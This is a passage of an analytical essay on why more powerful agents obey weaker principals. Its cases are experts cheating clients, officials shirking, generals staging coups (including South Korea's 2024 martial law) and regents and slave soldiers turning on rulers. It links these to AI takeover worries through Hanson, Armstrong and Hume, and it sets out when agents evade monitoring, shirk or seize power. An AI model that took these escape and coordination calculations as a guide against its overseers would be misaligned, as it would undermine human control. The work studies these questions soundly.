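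These results are better evidence about ordinary decency than about the professional norms Arrow had in mind, since the sellers were undergraduates with no professional training or colleagues. The stakes were also small, as undertreating a buyer earned a seller an extra euro. Liability is much harder to impose outside the laboratory, where no software prevents a surgeon from undertreating a patient. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court often cannot determine whether a treatment succeeded, for example whether the patient is still in pain.

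### Taxi drivers in Athens

Field studies avoid the problem of small stakes, but it is often hard to tell fraud from error or caution. A mechanic who replaces a sound part may think it is about to fail. Fraud is easier to identify in taxi rides, because an unnecessary detour doesn't benefit the passenger and a GPS logger can measure it to the metre.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) varied what the passenger seemed to know. Five undercover passengers, working in groups of three, took 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). One named the destination in Greek, another did the same but added that he didn't know the city, and the third said both things in English. Because the fare rules are the same all over Greece, only the English speaker seemed not to know them either. In an earlier, smaller version of the study,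 with 174 rides (Balafoutas and colleagues, 2011), the three set off within minutes of one another so that they met the same traffic.

Drivers took both kinds of stranger on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. They overcharged about one foreigner in five, compared with about one Greek speaker in twenty. Since the routes and fares were the same, the drivers must have been responding to what they thought the passenger would notice. They also preferred detours, the safer way of cheating. The average ride included a detour of 10%, or 1.3 km, but drivers manipulated the bill in only 11% of possible cases. Balafoutas and colleagues explain that a driver can always find an excuse for a detour, whereas a false fare is easy to prove and he can lose his licence for it.

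Incentives clearly matter, but they do not easily explain why drivers charged the other four in five foreigners the right fare, since most of these passengers would never have noticed an overcharge. A driver keeps all the extra money, even if he leases the taxi, because the lease costs a fixed sum per shift. He is also unlikely to meet the same passenger again in a city with 14,000 taxis. Some drivers may have feared that the passenger would show the receipt to someone who knew the rules, and others presumably thought that cheating a foreigner was wrong.

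Tang's *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) offers better evidence that drivers differ in this way. In New York, drivers take detours either almost always or almost never. They all face the same fares and penalties, so the difference probably lies in the drivers themselves. They may differ in nerve rather than conscience, though Tang finds that cultural attitudes plausibly explain part of the difference. Either way, a city can have stable groups of honest and dishonest drivers, and a passenger getting into a taxi can't tell which kind she has.

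### Doctors who become patients

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) compared childbirth patients who differed in medical knowledge. They matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's list of licensed physicians and found 3,286 first births to mothers who were doctors. They compared these with more than half a million first births in other families where at least one parent had a degree. American obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth (about $370 more at the rates of Medicare, the public insurer), and the operation takes less time on average. A woman in labour can rarely get a second opinion.

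Their model shows how much an informed patient can achieve even if the obstetrician has no scruples. Let z be the level of need at which a caesarean becomes the right choice, π the extra profit from operating, and p the chance, as the obstetrician sees it, that the patient can judge her own case. An informed patient refuses surgery she does not need and resents bad advice. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean once the patient's need reaches

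z − (1 − p) × π / (2p).

When p is 1, this equals z, the right threshold. When p is 0.5, the threshold is too low by 0.5π, and when p is 0.1, by 4.5π. So even a moderate chance that the patient will see through bad advice removes most of the error. If surgery is unprofitable, π is negative and the obstetrician operates too rarely.

The data fit this pattern. In ordinary hospitals, physician-mothers had a caesarean rate 2.14 percentage points (7%) lower than similar non-physician mothers, after adjusting for age, health and other factors. The entire gap came from unscheduled caesareans, which the obstetrician decided on during labour. In Texas the gap was 2.79 points, or 8.5%. Physician-mothers there whose specialties gave them relevant knowledge, such as surgeons and paediatricians, had rates about 4 points lower than non-physicians, while doctors in other fields had rates only about 1 point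 lower. Physician-mothers and their babies did not have worse health as a result, and in ordinary hospitals the mothers had fewer infections and serious tears.

Some Californian hospitals belong to a health insurer, which bears the cost of surgery and pays most of its doctors a salary. Mothers who were not physicians had caesarean rates almost 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, but physician-mothers had about the same rate in both. The comparison includes only 520 births to physicians in the insurer's hospitals. Johnson and Rehavi also cannot rule out that obstetricians take more care with colleagues, but professional courtesy would not easily explain why surgeons get more of this care than geriatricians.

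Arrow's doctor gives the same advice whatever the fee and whatever the patient knows. American obstetricians fell short of that standard, but the norm may still have some effect, since the gap is only about 2 percentage points in a caesarean rate of 29%. The guidelines on when to abandon labour are also often vague, so an obstetrician can favour the better-paid option while sincerely believing that she is following the rules. Norms probably restrain experts less when the experts cannot say exactly what would breach them.

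### Civil servants

Elected politicians rely on officials much as patients rely on doctors, except that officials often have their own opinions about policy. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates studied what keeps officials working. An official can shirk because she prefers leisure or dislikes the policy. She can also go further and sabotage the policy by putting effort into defeating it.

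Brehm and Gates drew on surveys of American federal employees, a questionnaire for social workers in North Carolina, and records of how police officers spent their shifts, made by observers who rode along with them. The police records are especially useful because they do not depend on officers admitting that they waste time. Brehm and Gates then tested how strongly differences in behaviour correlated with supervision, colleagues' conduct and officials' own attitudes to their jobs.

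Brehm and Gates found that most officials worked hard and that supervisors had little effect on how hard they worked. Officials' own preferences mattered most, including whether they felt the work was worth doing. Their colleagues were the next biggest influence, since people who are unsure how to behave copy those around them. Brehm and Gates concluded that a government influences its officials mainly by choosing whom to recruit.

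That conclusion may underrate supervisors. If they spend most of their time on the worst officers, the officers they visit most will look no better than the rest, even if the visits help. Every officer also knows that gross misconduct can end his career, but because that threat applies equally to everyone, it cannot explain differences between officers. The observers in the car may also have made officers behave better. Still, supervisors can rarely see what a patrol officer or social worker does all day, so much of the work plausibly depends on people who want to do it.

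Such officials are good evidence for goal alignment but weaker evidence for norm compliance. A social worker who works late because she believes in a welfare programme wants what the government wants. Her diligence does not show what she would do if a new government told her to cut the programme, and her commitment might make her more likely to resist.

### Experts who check other experts

People who cannot judge an expert can sometimes get another expert to do it. Governments leave much of the licensing of doctors to other doctors, patients ask for second opinions, and courts call expert witnesses in malpractice cases. These arrangements reduce q without requiring the weaker party to learn medicine, but someone still has to make sure that the second expert tells the truth.

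Some experts may be honest. Suppose that 27% of surgeons are, the same as the share of laboratory sellers with clean records, and that the rest always recommend an operation. A patient who doesn't need one has a 27% chance of hearing so from the first surgeon she asks. The chance that at least one surgeon tells her rises to 47% with two independent opinions and 61% with three. She can tell whom to believe, because in this example only honest surgeons advise against operating. But further opinions don't help if no surgeon is honest, or if the honest ones keep quiet to protect their colleagues.

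Tang's drivers, the sellers with clean records and the Athenian drivers who charged foreigners the right fare all suggest that a minority of experts is honest. Brehm and Gates also support the idea that colleagues influence one another, although the officials they studied could pick up bad habits from colleagues as easily as good ones. None of these studies shows that honest experts report dishonest ones. Licensing depends on such reports, because a board can strike off only the doctors it hears about.

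The other possibility is a checker who gains by exposing the rest. Competition between sellers did not reduce cheating in the laboratory, but these sellers could not inspect one another's repairs. They could undercut one another's prices, and Dulleck and colleagues deliberately left second opinions out of the design. The result is evidence against relying on price competition, but it does not show what a rival who could examine the car would do. Dulleck and colleagues mention theoretical work in which a seller lies about the diagnosis to stop the customer from buying the right repair from a competitor.

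The childbirth study comes closest to supporting this second route. A physician-mother can check her obstetrician's advice, and she has a strong interest in getting it right. This works even if she isn't especially honest. But her knowledge protects only her, so a patient without medical training has to find an expert whose interests match her own.

An expert with the opposite bias is easier to find but not always as useful. An insurer's doctor gains from refusing surgery, so he has a reason to expose a surgeon who operates too much. In the Californian hospitals that the insurer owned, mothers who were not doctors avoided many caesareans but had more haemorrhages and serious tears than mothers elsewhere. Some may have thought avoiding surgery was worth the added risk. A patient who hears from both sides learns that they disagree, but if either might be slanting the advice, she still needs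 someone she trusts to tell her which is right.

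## Generals and civilian governments

The army is the clearest case of a stronger party that could overpower the one it obeys. A patient who thinks her surgeon cheated her can sue him, and if she wins, bailiffs and police will enforce the judgment. A government that suspects its army has no comparable force to call on, because the army outguns the police and the people best equipped to arrest a general are other soldiers.

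In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist Samuel Finer listed an army's advantages over civilians. It is far better organised, many citizens revere it as a symbol of the nation, and it has the weapons. Finer therefore thought that people who study coups should explain why armies ever obey civilians, though they tend to ask why armies sometimes rebel.

### Professional soldiers

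The American political scientist Samuel Huntington had proposed an answer five years earlier, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that modern officers are professionals, like doctors. They are experts in managing violence, feel responsible to society for how they use it, and belong to a body with its own standards. Huntington advised civilians to let such officers run purely military matters. In return, the officers would stay out of politics and serve whoever lawfully held office. He called this objective control and contrasted it with subjective control, in which a party or social class fills the officer corps with people who share its outlook.

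Subjective control relies on the army sharing the government's goals, while objective control relies on the army following norms of obedience. An army of socialists will serve a socialist government but becomes a danger when conservatives win an election. Huntington had good reason to prefer objective control, because an army that obeys any lawful government is safe for both parties.

Finer doubted that professionalism produces this kind of obedience. The German and Japanese officer corps were highly trained, and both interfered deeply in politics. He also thought professionalism could push officers towards intervening. They may see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the ministers in office. As experts, they may think that only they can judge how large the army should be or what weapons it needs. And soldiers trained to fight foreign armies may resent a government that orders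 them to break strikes. Finer concluded that professional officers stay out of politics only if they also believe that civilians ought to be in charge.

Huntington's theory that professional officers accept civilian rule is circular if accepting civilian rule is part of what "professional" means. No coup could then count against the theory, because he could answer that officers who seize power are not really professional. He did deny that Japan's officers had a professional spirit. The same problem arises whenever someone explains a stronger party's obedience by its good values and then cites the obedience as proof of those values.

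To avoid the circle, one has to measure professionalism by something other than obedience, such as years of schooling or promotion on merit. Brazil then becomes a difficult case for Huntington. In the 1970s, the political scientist Alfred Stepan described how Brazil's war college had taught officers about economic development and internal security as well as war. The officers came to think they could run the country better than the politicians, and in 1964 they took power and kept it for 21 years. They were more educated than their predecessors, but their education had not taught them to defer to civilians, so the content of training seems to matter more than the amount.

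### Officers who weigh the odds

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver tried to explain obedience without assuming that officers have any particular values. He treated the government as a principal and the army as its agent, as economists do with shareholders and executives. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirk" when they don't. A general who opposes an intervention may shirk by exaggerating the number of troops it needs, leaking his objections to a newspaper or carrying out the order slowly.

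In Feaver's account, officers decide whether to shirk based on how far their wishes differ from the government's, how likely civilians are to notice, and how likely they are to punish what they notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general gains 10 from shirking and loses 40 if punished, and that civilians notice shirking 80% of the time. If they punish half of what they notice, his expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 16, so he works. If they punish only a fifth of it, his expected loss falls to 6.4, and he shirks even though they are watching him as closely as before.

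Feaver's evidence comes from the United States. Huntington had warned that a liberal society would struggle to support the forces it needed for the Cold War unless it became more conservative. Feaver found that American society did not change as Huntington thought it must, and that civilians interfered in military affairs throughout, yet the country prevailed and its officers mostly obeyed. He attributed their obedience partly to their expectation of being punished if they disobeyed. President Truman had made that threat credible in 1951 when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, for publicly opposing his war policy.

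In the 1990s, civilians still monitored the army closely, but senior officers resisted more openly. They fought President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and they argued in public against intervening in Bosnia. Feaver thinks that the goals of officers and civilians diverged further after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that officers doubted whether Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam, was in a position to punish them. This fits the example above, in which the general shirks because punishment, but not detection, has become less likely.

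The evidence is suggestive, but it covers one country and a modest number of disputes. The punishment officers expected is also hard to measure except by looking at how they behaved, and a theory that infers low expected punishment from shirking would be as circular as Huntington's. The range of misconduct is also narrow, since American generals have exaggerated troop numbers but have not tried to overthrow a president. Feaver's calculation can explain why a general does or doesn't leak. It is much less clear that fear of dismissal explains why he doesn't attempt a coup, since a general who succeeded could not be dismissed.

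### Who punishes the army?

MacArthur commanded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and Truman could not have removed him by force. The dismissal worked because MacArthur went home and the officers under him began taking orders from his successor, Matthew Ridgway. If they had all kept obeying MacArthur, Truman's order would have had no effect.

Every sanction on a general depends on someone else to carry it out. A minister can order a colonel to arrest him, but something has to make the colonel comply. If the colonel complies out of fear of the military police, something has to make them comply too. However many enforcers are added, someone in the chain must obey without being forced to, or the threat is empty. For a general, then, the sanction S in the opening section's condition for obedience depends on whether other armed people obey, although that section made it look like a fixed fact,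 such as the length of a prison sentence.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes raised this problem in *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war he had lived through. One speaker asks what can make people obey the law if they do not know their duty. He considers the answer that an army can, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" Hobbes mentions the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's slave soldiers, who had killed their own ruler in 1622. In "Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he explains that threats fail against people this powerful because they regard punishment as an act of war and fight back if they think they are strong enough.

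Hobbes's remedy, as Bejan (2010) describes it in *Teaching the Leviathan*, was for the ruler to supervise what universities, preachers and parents taught about the duty to obey. Rulers cannot see everything, and subjects will break the law when they hope to get away with it, so they need a reason to obey even when nobody is watching. Bejan warns against reading this as a turn from fear to moral conviction. Much of the teaching was meant to make people better at calculating their own interest by reminding them how terrible civil war would be. But Hobbes also hoped that ordinary people would come to love obedience, which is closer to a shared norm.

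Education does not fully solve the problem. Hobbes expected some people to reject the official doctrine, and he wanted the ruler to punish those who taught anything else. The ruler therefore needs obedient enforcers to carry out the programme that is supposed to produce them, so he has to start with at least a few people who already accept his authority.

Hume argued more generally in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers have nothing to rely on but opinion, because the governed always have more force. He applied this even to despots. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The argument depends on rulers needing many willing people to use force, which might stop being true if AI systems replaced soldiers.

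Hume included two kinds of belief in "opinion". Opinion of right is the belief that a ruler is entitled to power, and opinion of interest is the belief that the government benefits people generally and is about as good as any they could easily get instead. An officer who holds only the second obeys because he sees no better alternative, so in this report's terms, dependence and a poor outside option restrain him. Hume ranked fear and hope of reward below both kinds of opinion. He argued that one man can overpower only a few people by himself, so nobody would have reason to fear a tyrant whose authority rested on fear alone. The rest of a tyrant's power must come either from our own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others".

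The last phrase weakens the case for shared norms more than Hume seems to have intended. A king whose ten guards all despise him can still be safe if each guard believes that the other nine are loyal and would kill any guard who rebelled. All ten then obey because of what they believe about one another, even if those beliefs are false.

### Obedience as a guess about other soldiers

Naunihal Singh applied this kind of reasoning to real coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that coups resemble coordination games, in which each player mainly wants to do what the others do, more than battles or elections. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting fellow soldiers. Plotters therefore try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, which can make a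 radio station more useful to them than an armoury.

In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They nominally commanded overwhelming force, but their televised press conference was feeble, and the state news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders who might have stormed the Russian parliament waited to see what others would do, and the coup collapsed within three days.

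A colonel's choice can be put in numbers. He has no views about democracy and cares only about what happens to him.

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | 20 | −100 |
| He stays loyal | −40 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) on average and staying loyal is worth −40p. Joining is better only when p is above 0.625. The colonel will therefore obey a government he doesn't care about even if he thinks the coup is slightly more likely to succeed than fail. He will also desert that government within an afternoon if a convincing broadcast raises his estimate of p above 0.625.

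This answers Hobbes's question without appealing to shared values. The colonel obeys because he expects the military police to obey, and they obey because they expect the same of him, so the chain of command doesn't need someone at the end who obeys out of conviction. But the same reasoning supports a junta just as well, since officers who all expect one another to follow the general will follow him. Something has to explain why they expect one another to side with the elected government, and the obvious candidates are a constitution that everyone knows, a long record without coups, and some officers' reputation for principle.

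A few principled officers can prevent a coup by deterring others from joining. Suppose ten colonels face the payoffs above, and each assumes that a coup's chance of success equals the share of the other nine who will join. If none has any scruples, a coup that everyone expects to succeed will succeed. If four are known to refuse on principle, each of the remaining six can count on at most five of the other nine, or 56%. That is below the 62.5% needed to make joining worthwhile, so none of them joins. With only three principled colonels, the figure would be six out of nine, or 67%, and the coup could go ahead.

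An officer's reputation for principle would deter the others from a coup even if he had no conscience. If ten colonels were all opportunists but each believed that four of the others were principled, they would still stay in their barracks. Norms can thus restrain an army partly through soldiers who do not hold them, which makes it even harder to tell from an army's good conduct how many of its officers are principled.

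Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose dataset journalists and scholars usually cite, recorded 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, or about seven and a half a year. Of these, 227, just under half, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. By late 2023, after coups in Niger and Gabon, the total was around 490, and the success rate was still about half. Soldiers have since taken power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, both in late 2025, and failed in Benin.

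Officers with hopeless prospects rarely attempt coups, so the coups that nobody attempted would presumably have succeeded much less often than those that were tried. A general therefore should not assume that his own chances are even. With the opening section's invented numbers, the expected gain at even odds is 50 and the expected sanction is 100, so the sanction alone would deter a general with no norms. The counts are therefore compatible with self-interest alone explaining most obedience.

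Coup attempts are also very uneven across countries. Bolivia has had more than twenty since 1950, and Sweden has had none. In 1990, the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups are more likely in poor countries and in countries that have recently had one. A coordination theorist would say that officers learn from a past coup that their colleagues will go along with the next, while someone who believes in norms would say that a past coup weakens a taboo. Both probably happen, and they are hard to separate statistically. Still, it seems more likely that most Swedish officers over the past two centuries never considered a coup than that they kept checking whether p had passed 0.625.

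Even an army that stays united may need civilians' cooperation. In March 1920, General Walther von Lüttwitz and the politician Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with a brigade of marines. The German army's leaders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, and the elected government fled. The trade unions then called a general strike, senior civil servants refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not hand over money without a proper signature. No soldier had punished Kapp, so sanctions in the usual sense had failed, but he gave up after four days because he could not run a country whose people would not work for him.

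### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Officers in Seoul had to make these calculations within a few hours one night, and several later explained themselves under oath. At about 10:30 in the evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and of anti-state activity. A decree in the name of the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But under the constitution a majority of the Assembly could require the president to lift martial law, so the Assembly could still end it if its members were able to meet.

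The army mobilised about 1,600 soldiers, according to prosecutors. Special forces landed by helicopter next to the Assembly shortly before midnight and broke in through the windows. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted it at around half past four.

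Yoon has denied ordering anyone to remove the lawmakers. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, testified that the president phoned him before the vote and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon had given such orders. The soldiers had enough force to carry them out, since mostly unarmed office workers stood in their way, but they never cleared the chamber.

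| Officer | What he did | Reason he gave | Type of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak | Did not order his troops to drag lawmakers out | The order was clearly illegal, and his soldiers would have had to answer for it in court | Norm, and fear of punishment |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Told his commander to reconsider, and stopped reinforcements before a bridge leading to the Assembly | His unit could not do this alone, and the commander should first talk to the Special Warfare Command | Expectations about others, and probably a norm |
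| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, special forces | Did not pass on the order to remove lawmakers | A soldier owes obedience only for tasks that protect the country and its people | Norm |
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, Capital Defense Command | Held back clearance for the helicopters, delaying them by about forty minutes | Nobody had told him the purpose of the flight | Norm of following procedure |

Other officers resisted less visibly. The Defense Counterintelligence Command sent teams to take computer servers from the election commission. The command's lawyers objected that this would be unlawful, and some of the teams waited in their vehicles or at motorway rest stops instead of going in.

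Taken at face value, these reasons suggest that norms guided the officers, but they gave them after martial law had failed, when it was safer to say they had acted on principle than to say they had waited to see who would win. Kwak also had charges to worry about. Kim Hyung-ki's testimony is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because he told the court to punish him for insubordination if that would spare his subordinates. The timing also supports norms a little, because Kwak and Cho both described receiving their orders before or around the time of the vote, when the lawmakers had not yet won. But they knew that crowds had gathered outside and that the country was watching on live video.

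In this case, an officer's fear of punishment is hard to separate from his expectations about what other officers would do. An officer who refused orders could have faced a court martial for disobedience if martial law had lasted, while one who complied could face trial for insurrection if it collapsed. Which punishment he should fear depended on who would be in power a week later, and that depended on what officers like him did.

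South Korean history gave them a reason to fear the second even if martial law succeeded. General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup that began in December 1979 and ruled until 1988. In 1996 a court sentenced him to death. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and he received a pardon in 1997. The condition for obedience assumed that a plotter escapes the sanction if he wins. With a 99% chance of success, the restraints in the opening section's example fell 17 short of the gain. A 30% chance that a later government will punish the plotter on the same scale adds about 59 to the restraints, enough to make him obey. This threat only works if the army lets the later government hold its trials. President Kim Young-sam had prepared for that in 1993 by removing members of Hanahoe, the private network of officers through which Chun had organised his coup.

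Yoon had tried to put loyal men in charge of the military. He, his defence minister Kim Yong-hyun and the counterintelligence commander Yeo In-hyung had all attended the same high school. Huntington would call this subjective control, and it seems to have worked at the top, since those men passed the orders on. The colonels and lieutenant colonels who had to carry out the orders resisted more, and Yoon had not picked them for their loyalty.

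The Constitutional Court voted eight to none to remove Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It found that the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly. In February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. Both appealed. Prosecutors had also charged Kwak, because he had obeyed earlier orders and sent his soldiers to the Assembly before refusing the last one.

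Most of the army did the same. Nearly every unit ordered to move did so, and soldiers refused mainly when they would have had to lay hands on elected politicians. An officer who would do a great deal for a president but whose norms rule out certain means would behave this way. So would a cautious officer, since dragging out a lawmaker on camera is much easier to prosecute than riding in a helicopter.

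The officers who refused to clear the chamber for Yoon had to believe, or expect others to believe, that the law limited what even he could order. This is also not quite the norm Finer had in mind. Yoon was a civilian, the elected president and the army's lawful commander, so an army that believed only in obeying civilians would have carried out his order.

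## Regents, palace guards and slave soldiers

The South Korean colonels could cite a constitution that limited even the president. For most of history, a ruler whose guardian or bodyguards turned on him had no court to appeal to, and often no other soldiers nearby.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom. He suspects that more capable agents would leave the child better off.

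Stuart Armstrong answered with the examples of three rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard, who held the title of Protector, deposed him within three months and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. In China, the dowager empress Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Guangxu is the weakest example because, although he took the throne at three, he was 27 when she confined him.

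A commenter replied that anyone can pick examples like these from a list of deposed children. Armstrong's broader point about kings who lost their thrones to advisers may weaken his case, since most of those kings were adults. If advisers depose adults as often as children, a wider gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't seem to make the ruler less safe. His argument therefore depends on whether child rulers fell more often than adult ones. The commenter acknowledged that even this comparison cannot show what happens when advisers become much more capable, because a child's advisers are about as capable as an adult's.

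### How often child rulers fell

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They count a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They count a child as the monarch even while a regent governs for him.

Monarchs who came to the throne young were less likely to be deposed. Among monarchs who had been on the throne equally long, each additional year of age at accession was associated with about a 2% higher risk of deposition, so someone crowned at 30 would face about one and a half times the risk of someone crowned at 10. Under John Morby's older classification of depositions, the increase was about 1% a year and no longer statistically significant. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that nobles had more reason to stay loyal to a young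 king because he could reward them for decades.

This is weak evidence against Armstrong. In the model, every year of age has the same effect, and most of the monarchs were adults when they were crowned. Differences between 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds could produce the whole estimate even if ten-year-olds were in more danger than either. In an unstable kingdom, the nobles might also have passed over a child in favour of an adult uncle, in which case the children who did become kings already had safer thrones. The estimate is about the same when Kokkonen and Sundell compare only monarchs of the same state, so this kind of selection is less likely to be the whole explanation.

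A bigger difficulty is that a regent who already exercises a child's power has little need to depose him. Cixi governed China for years in Guangxu's name and never took his title. Data on depositions can show that boy rulers kept their thrones, but not that anyone obeyed them.

Historians have also become less pessimistic about child kings. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* rejects the idea that a child's rule inevitably led to instability. Rivals often killed boy heirs in the early Middle Ages, but the risk had fallen by the eleventh century. *Ruling Children* (Ward, 2022) describes eight boys who became kings in England, Scotland, France or Germany before they turned fifteen. Magnates often swore fidelity to royal children before they inherited, and a child's reign required more collective decision-making. A regent therefore had to work with other powerful men who had sworn the same oath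 and would notice if he broke it.

William Marshal is the best-known loyal regent. Oxford University Press' *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) mentions the civil war he fought for Henry III, who became king in 1216 at the age of nine. Marshal had a reputation for keeping his word, but he also had no claim to the throne, and the other barons were unlikely to accept him as king. Richard, by contrast, was an adult prince of the royal family. English common law accounted for this difference in one common type of landholding by giving the care of a child heir to the nearest relative who could not inherit the land. Such a guardian had less to gain from the child's death, so his good behavior depended less on his scruples.

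### Soldiers without a country

Bodyguards pose the same problem as regents, since they are armed and stand next to the ruler. In AD 193, the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, killed the emperor Pertinax and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. He lasted nine weeks, until Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the Danube legions, which the guard was far too weak to resist. Severus dismissed the guardsmen and replaced them with his own soldiers.

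Muslim rulers tried to make their guards less dangerous to them by buying slaves to serve as soldiers. The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who came to power in Baghdad in 833, built up an army of enslaved Turks from Central Asia. They had no relatives in the city and no stake in its quarrels. When they clashed with the people of Baghdad, he moved the capital to Samarra, about 125 kilometres away. In 861, less than twenty years after his death, Turkish officers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Over the next nine years the troops overthrew three more caliphs.

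Later rulers kept the idea anyway, and the sultans of Egypt developed it furthest. Slave dealers bought boys abroad, many of them Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The boys came from non-Muslim peoples because Islamic law forbade the enslavement of free Muslims. In Egypt they converted to Islam, lived together in barracks, and spent years learning to fight on horseback with the lance and bow. When they finished, their master freed them and gave them a horse, weapons and an income. These soldiers were called mamluks, from an Arabic word for something owned.

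A freed mamluk still owed nearly everything to the man who had bought him. He often spoke the local language badly and had no family in Egypt. His sons were freeborn Muslims, so they normally could not join the elite corps, and he could not found a line of military nobles. The ruler had to buy new boys for each generation. The master had made the mamluk highly dependent on him and left him with a very poor outside option. He was also trying to create a personal loyalty like a son's. That is closer to a shared norm, but it was a norm of serving him rather than obeying whoever held his office.

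The system could work well while the master lived. In 1239, most of his troops deserted al-Salih Ayyub, a prince of Egypt's ruling family, but his mamluks stayed. After he became sultan the next year, he bought many more, perhaps a thousand, and housed them on an island in the Nile.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in November 1249, while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed the death until his son Turanshah could arrive, and the mamluks helped to defeat the French. Turanshah then gave important posts to followers he had brought with him and threatened the men who had served his father. They killed him in May 1250 and put Shajar al-Durr on the throne. She soon married Aybak, a mamluk commander, and gave up the throne to him. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

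Personal loyalty and self-interest both fit this story. The mamluks had perhaps loved the father, and they owed the son nothing. They were also about to lose their positions to the son's dependants. A sultan who wanted reliable servants had good reason to bring in new men who depended on him, and this gave his predecessor's men a strong motive to stop him.

After 1250 this conflict recurred at most successions. A dying sultan often left the throne to a son, and the commanders let the boy reign until one of them was strong enough to take over. Eight sons of the sultan al-Nasir Muhammad held the throne in the twenty years after he died in 1341, some as children and most as puppets. Sultans tried to protect themselves with rival groups of slaves. Qalawun, who ruled from 1279 to 1290, bought thousands of Circassians from the Caucasus and housed them in the towers of the Cairo citadel, partly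 to balance the Turks. In 1382 a Circassian, Barquq, took the throne.

### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans created the Janissaries in the late fourteenth century, first from prisoners of war and then through a levy of Christian boys from the Balkans. Officials sent the boys to Turkish farming families to learn the language and Islam, and then to the barracks. Janissaries lived on the sultan's pay, could not marry while they served, and were not supposed to practise a trade. They were among the best infantry in Europe.

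The Janissaries put pressure on a sultan within a few generations of the corps' founding. Mehmed II first came to the throne at twelve, when his father retired, and in 1446 the Janissaries revolted over their pay. He raised it, and his father soon returned to power. Mehmed became sultan again in 1451, and the same corps served him well now that he was an adult with authority of his own. He conquered Constantinople two years later. In 1512 the Janissaries helped Mehmed's grandson Selim force his own father from the throne. New sultans came to owe them a large bonus on taking office.

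The rules that isolated the Janissaries broke down during the sixteenth century. They married and enrolled their sons in the corps, and many opened shops or joined craft guilds because their pay was falling behind prices. The corps grew from about 8,000 men in the 1520s to nearly 40,000 by 1609. In 1622 the Janissaries deposed the young sultan Osman II because they suspected he was planning to raise another army, and he was dead within days. In 1807 they also deposed Selim III, who had raised one.

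His cousin Mahmud II prepared for years and succeeded. During a Janissary revolt in 1808, Mahmud had his half-brother killed. This left Mahmud the only surviving man of the dynasty, so the Janissaries could not replace him without ending the family they claimed to serve. He then promoted officers he trusted and won over the religious scholars. In June 1826, when the Janissaries rebelled against another new army, his artillery shelled their barracks in Istanbul. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps.

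### Why dependence failed

Dependence restrains a soldier less when a successful rebellion would give him the treasury that pays him. With the opening section's numbers for that situation, a soldier with no norms and an ordinary dependence of 30 rebels when his chance of success passes about 70%. If his master raises that dependence to 500, he waits until his chance passes 87.5%. That helps the master, but a guard alone with the ruler in the capital may have an even better chance.

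Isolation also made a plot by the soldiers more likely to succeed. It was meant to leave them with no ties except to their master, but it also tied them to several hundred comrades. The boys grew up together in the same barracks, and mamluks who had served the same master had strong duties to one another. A mamluk therefore knew better whom he could trust in a plot than a soldier in an ordinary army would.

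When the master died, the soldiers lost the one person they depended on, unless his heir could take his place. An heir who inherits a treasury can keep paying them, but he did not buy them, free them or bring them up. He may also have dependants of his own to reward, as Turanshah did.

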